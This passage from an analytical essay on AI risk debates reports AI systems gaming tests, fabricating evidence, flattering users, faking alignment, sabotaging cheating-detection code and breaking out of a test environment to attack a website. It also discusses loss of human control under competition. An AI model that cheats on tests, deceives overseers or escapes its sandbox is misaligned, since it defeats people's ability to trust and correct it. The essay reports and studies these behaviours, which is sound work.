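Belrose also expected little consequentialism because predicting what a plan will do in the world generally takes more computation than checking whether it has the right features, and is less reliable, so real agents often don't look far ahead. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought this counted against Belrose in the long run. If systems rely on habits because they lack the computing power to plan, they should plan more as they get more of it. He compared this to top athletes who retrain their most basic skills from first principles, taking ten times as long, because they have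 no other way left to improve. He expected models to make a similar switch at some scale, but didn't say when.

The prediction is plausible but doesn't follow from more computation alone, which can also give a model better habits. Planning has its clearest advantage in unfamiliar situations where no habit fits, and Mowshowitz had argued that agents gain most in strange situations. How dangerous this advantage is depends on what the system is planning for.

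### Cheating models

By May 2025 Mowshowitz thought the problems he had worried about were appearing ahead of schedule, in forms that were fairly harmless and easy to spot. OpenAI had just withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users absurdly, much as the habit follower learns to praise bad business plans. OpenAI's o3 made up evidence, including a memo it attributed to an "off-record email". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated to make software tests pass. Mowshowitz also repeated a story that a GPT model had stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users were quicker to click thumbs-down. He thought developers who reward a result also reinforce whatever tends to go with it, and so create drives that nobody intended. He considered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an exception that didn't lie, flatter users or cheat.

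In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a model learns to exploit flaws in its tests. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the test program quit early and report success, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training where these tricks worked. As they expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to do things nobody had rewarded, including pretending to be aligned and cooperating with malicious users. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

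The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior went away. This is hard to explain if the model had simply learned to pursue reward, because the permission didn't change what earned reward. It fits better with Belrose's picture of learned dispositions, in which a model that cheats against its instructions also learns other misbehavior associated with cheating. But it also suggests that those dispositions are fragile, whereas Belrose had called friendly ones "quite robust". The experiment doesn't show how often models discover ways to cheat unaided, since the researchers supplied them.

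More recent tests found that cheating varies widely between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measured how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training evidently doesn't make every model cheat to the same degree, and some of the most capable models cheat least. This is evidence against any simple version of Mowshowitz's prediction in which more computing power makes models exploit their tasks more. It is weaker evidence against his actual prediction, because a capable planner might behave well only because it recognizes a test, and a low score can't distinguish that from honest habits.

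Optimists can accept all these failures and argue that developers will learn from them. One who was debating a researcher at Anthropic compared AI to bridges, where engineers learn from a collapse how to build the next bridge. On this view, xAI learned what not to do next time when its Grok model called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. The optimist also thought the older pessimistic view had predicted badly, because today's capable AIs don't generally look like ruthless optimizers. The Anthropic researcher agreed that current models are quite well aligned, but expected the problem to get harder as developers train models harder on objectives that reward gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The researcher's main fear was that a misaligned model would sabotage safety research and help make its successor loyal to itself, which would hide the failure people needed to learn from.

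In *Is o3 AGI?*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz also discussed why we should be grateful that models are showing these tendencies while they are still relatively weak. He is less confident that developers will correct them properly. In a later episode that year, *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he argued against rewarding a model for results while penalizing it for bad thoughts in its written reasoning. The penalties may help for a while, but if cheating still earns a reward, they risk teaching the model to cheat without writing about it. Permitting the cheating, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it doesn't penalize any thoughts, but they had to know about the cheating first.

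## Whether controllable AIs would leave people in control

Suppose developers solved these problems and every AI did what its user asked. Many people assume that humanity would be safe as long as nobody used AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose. In January 2024 Cate Hall asked which assumptions people in debates about existential risk accept too easily, and Daniel Eth named this one. Eth saw a good chance that competition would lead to catastrophe by default even if AIs did what people intended. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Meet the New Year*, made Eth's answer his top pick.

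### What the 1% leaves out

"AI is easy to control" estimates a 1% chance of human extinction, which it calls "a tail risk worth considering". Most of the essay is about whether control has an easy technical solution. Byrnes pointed out that AI could still take over even if such a solution existed, because people might not use it.

Byrnes gave several reasons why someone might build an AI whose desire for some result is stronger than its obedience. A person who badly wants better solar cells, or victory in a war, may decide that the best approach is to build an AI that wants the same thing just as badly. Others will think it unethical to build only servants, or will trust a safeguard that doesn't work. A few welcome human extinction because they see AI as the next step in evolution. Byrnes therefore expected a world with both closely supervised AIs and AIs that ruthlessly seek power, and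 he leaned toward thinking that humanity wouldn't survive it. He admitted he was very uncertain, but didn't believe that anyone could think carefully about the subject and put the risk as low as 1%.

Belrose's first reply skipped this part of his post. When a reader asked why, Belrose explained in the comments under *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that the 1% excludes "misuse-flavored failure modes", which makes the estimate narrower than it looks. If a reckless company built a power-hungry AI and everyone died, most people would call it extinction from AI, but it isn't clear that the 1% includes this case.

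The excluded risk may be the larger one. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that superintelligence is dangerous mainly because of the power it gives and the dangerous technologies it makes easier to create, whether or not any AI escapes control. Nielsen thinks many people find rogue AI implausible and so mistakenly dismiss the whole risk. On this view, better control could make things worse, because much alignment work also speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

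### Good AIs against rogue ones

Belrose later replied to Byrnes that good people have kept rogue people more or less under control for millennia, and considered this strong evidence that good AIs will do the same to rogue AIs. The outcome also depends on whether attack is easier than defense. Belrose found the evidence mixed but weakly expected defense to have the advantage, mainly through centralization of power.

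One reader asked whether the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans were evidence that this control had been insufficient. Another cited the conquistadors and the times the world came close to nuclear war, and put the odds at roughly 50/50. Belrose replied that, judging by human history, the chance of one rogue actor causing a catastrophe is far below 50%.

That may be true of lone criminals, whom the rest of society vastly outnumbers. The slave trade is a harder case for Belrose because those responsible were often powerful and acted within their own laws, and their victims could do little to stop them. A society in which AIs are far more capable than people could be closer to that situation than to ordinary policing.

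The reader who gave 50/50 odds also worried that a rapid jump in AI abilities would leave no time to build defenses. Belrose called a sudden intelligence explosion "pretty ludicrous", but agreed that AI might go from matching human professionals to being roughly five times better in under a year. That possibility weakens the appeal to history, because societies had generations to develop courts and police.

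Mowshowitz also quoted a different objection from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad. Dalrymple argued that anything that copies itself tends to displace whatever else is there, so bad AIs can grab resources and use tactics that good AIs rule out. He also offered a reply to this objection: good AIs might have a head start of several years, which they could use to build a massive advantage safely and ethically. That would take coordination, which he thought was realistic.

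### Obedient AIs in competition

Mowshowitz's own argument doesn't assume that any AIs go rogue. He made it while commenting on an exchange between Belrose and Critch. Critch had predicted that "literally every human institution will probably fail or become fully dehumanized" by about 2040. He said a full argument would have to detail how each institution fails, though he believed that much the same competitive process would cause all the failures.

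In one of Critch's stories, the "production web", companies must adopt AI managers or fall behind. The automated companies form their own economy, beyond the reach of regulators, and keep maximizing production until they have used up the farmland and drinking water that people need. Belrose agreed that this would be bad, partly because no single person would be responsible for controlling the AI managers. Belrose wanted individuals to have AIs "they actually control (not merely via an API)", rather than only access to a model on a company's servers. These people could then run companies in which AIs did most of the work and a human set the overall direction.

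Mowshowitz thought that, of all the futures in which AIs do what people specify, this was the "most hopelessly doomed". His reasoning has four steps:

1. Supervising an AI slows it down.
2. People and companies that supervise less outcompete those that supervise more.
3. So people hand over more and more decisions, even when everyone means well.
4. So a world of many obedient AIs, each working for one person, is unstable, and people lose control of it.

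Suppose a company's AI takes one minute to make a decision, and a manager takes nine minutes to check one while the AI waits. Later the company gets an AI that is ten times faster. With these invented numbers, the company makes this many decisions per hour:

| Policy | AI takes 1 minute | AI takes 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 60 | 600 |
| Check 1 decision in 100 | 55 | 316 |
| Check everything | 6 | 6.6 |

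Checking every decision is far too slow with either AI. Checking the most important decision in every hundred barely reduces the slower AI's output, but it cuts the faster AI's output nearly in half. To bring the loss back down to what it was with the slower AI, the manager can check only one decision in a thousand. As AIs get faster, people can keep supervision from greatly reducing output only by checking a smaller share of what the AI does.

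The journalist Timothy Lee doubted the first premise, that human leadership would be a handicap. He thought AIs would never make better chief executives than people, because a human executive can always ask an AI for advice, while an AI can't shake an investor's hand. Byrnes answered with a parody in which a seven-year-old executive can always ask an adult for advice and has adorable dimples. Lee is right that some customers will insist on dealing with a person. But an AI's advice helps an executive only if they can tell when to follow it, and an executive who always follows it isn't supervising the AI.

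**Premise 2.** A company gains by dropping supervision only if mistakes cost it little. Suppose each decision by the slower AI earns $1 and one unchecked decision in a hundred goes wrong. Checking every decision is then better for the company than checking none only if the average mistake costs it more than $90. Many mistakes cost far more than that, but often someone else bears the cost. The law can make the company pay instead. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 interview, Mowshowitz favored strict liability, perhaps even criminal, for developers whose AIs do things that would be crimes if a person did them intentionally.

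Dalrymple thought developers might also agree to be careful. He compared their situation to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who can't rely on the others does better catching a hare alone. Nobody gains by leaving a hunt that everyone else has joined, and Dalrymple said people in experiments cooperate 60–70% of the time. Mowshowitz thought he was broadly right. The companies in the table are in a worse position than the hunters, because each gains by dropping its checks whatever its rivals do. They would need penalties or a shared fear of disaster to make cooperation stable.

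The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts nearly the opposite of Mowshowitz's third step. It expects people and organizations to stay in control, and controlling AI to make up a growing part of people's jobs. It also expects AI to take decades to transform the economy, which would leave time to adjust. However, the forecast is for a world without superintelligence, an idea the paper considers incoherent as people usually describe it, so the forecast applies little to the systems Mowshowitz has in mind.

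Later events are more favorable to Mowshowitz. He noted in the interview that people kept using OpenAI's o3 even though it lied to them, because it was the best reasoning model available. He also discussed an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By his account, nobody had made sure the test environment was cut off from the internet, and nobody looked at it for a week. Neither model was obedient in the sense assumed here, and carelessness isn't the same as competitive pressure. Still, a leading developer neglected supervision when it would have taken very little effort.

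The commenter who had defended Belrose's view of friendly training thought Critch was far too confident, because societies can notice what is happening and decide not to go along with it. The commenter argued that someone who reasoned like Critch in 1830 would have been sure that competition would keep wages from ever improving and that 2023 would be a horrible dystopia. The commenter didn't consider an economic race to the bottom extremely unlikely, but compared being nearly certain of one to past predictions of disaster from overpopulation.

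This is a good reason to treat Critch's date as only a guess. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because employers in 1830 needed workers, who could therefore bargain and strike. Mowshowitz made the related point a week later that competition had served people well because people were doing the optimizing. If AIs did nearly all the work, people would have to rely on governments to protect them, and would have to act before handing the decisions of government to AIs too.

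Even if all four steps are right, people could lose control without going extinct. Obedient AIs might keep looking after owners who no longer understand what the AIs are doing. Extinction would require something like the end of Critch's story, in which the automated economy takes resources that people need to live. The podcaster Robert Wiblin joked that humans will always find a productive use for gorillas, however capable humans become, implying that more capable AIs might have no use for people. Gorillas have survived, but their future depends on what people decide to do with their forests. Mowshowitz's argument therefore supports the claim that people would lose control more strongly than it refutes the 1% estimate of extinction risk.

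### Releasing the weights

Belrose's plan seems to require that individuals have the weights of their AIs, or at least run the models themselves. Otherwise the company running a model could change it or cut off their access. This is hard to reconcile with Belrose's hope that centralized power will favor defense. Governments could keep the strongest AIs and let individuals have weaker ones, but then people's safety would depend mostly on the governments.

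Mowshowitz worries about what happens when nobody can restrict a model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he argued that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. His argument about competition gives another reason for concern, since anyone who has the weights can run a model without supervision, and its developer can't take it back.

A possible compromise is to train models so that developers can withhold dangerous areas of knowledge from the version they release. Mowshowitz doubted that the knowledge would stay out once other people fine-tuned the model, or that every developer would voluntarily weaken its own product. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, replied that Chinese developers might not have a choice, because the Chinese government already reviews models before release.

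The case against restrictions is also about control. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that a future under a small group of unelected people would be bad even if everyone were well off. It urges caution about measures that give more control to a "good" AI, reduce competition between AI companies or keep advanced AI for a few, and argues that restrictions should target specific, measurable risks. That standard works better for cyberattacks, where a test can measure how well a model hacks, than for the danger Mowshowitz describes. No test of a single model can measure how much control people will give up once everyone has one.

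### One dominant power or many

By August 2026 Mowshowitz was presenting this as a choice between two bad options, both of which he said "sound terrifying." If one group has dominant power, it doesn't have to be perfectly efficient or worry about a more ruthless competitor, and it can keep AIs from controlling some areas of life. Premise 2 would no longer apply, but that group would be making the decisions for everyone else. If power is spread out, nobody is making the decisions, and competition keeps giving AIs control over more of civilization.

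Mowshowitz thought people usually choose according to the danger they understand. Those who viscerally understand the danger of concentrated power reject such power and hope that superintelligence isn't real, without noticing that they have ruled out every solution to the problem of competition.

Labenz mentioned that Dalrymple had lowered his estimate of the chance of doom from around 70% to under 5%. Dalrymple now believed that training models on a written set of principles makes them good, and that the market would push developers toward this method. Mowshowitz replied that if the chance of alignment were 95%, the chance of doom would be at least 5% and could be higher, because aligned superintelligences competing for resources could still leave people powerless.

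If misalignment always leads to disaster, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95*q*, where *q* is the chance of disaster when AIs are aligned. With *q* at 20%, the total is 24%. If we treat Belrose and Pope's 1% as the risk from misaligned AI alone, the total stays below 2% only if *q* is about 1% or less. Belrose could object that 5% isn't a minimum, since good AIs might stop misaligned ones before they cause a disaster. That would reduce the first term but not *q*.

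Mowshowitz wanted governments first to waive antitrust law so that AI companies could test each other's models and make safety agreements, and then to open similar channels to China. He also wanted to slow development by limiting training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models. He thought that delaying public releases alone might not slow companies down, and would widen the gap between the models they use internally and those the public can see. He said he would advocate a global pause if AIs began to automate AI research on a large scale and improve themselves, or if a biological or cyber threat arose that developers couldn't beat by releasing a better model first.
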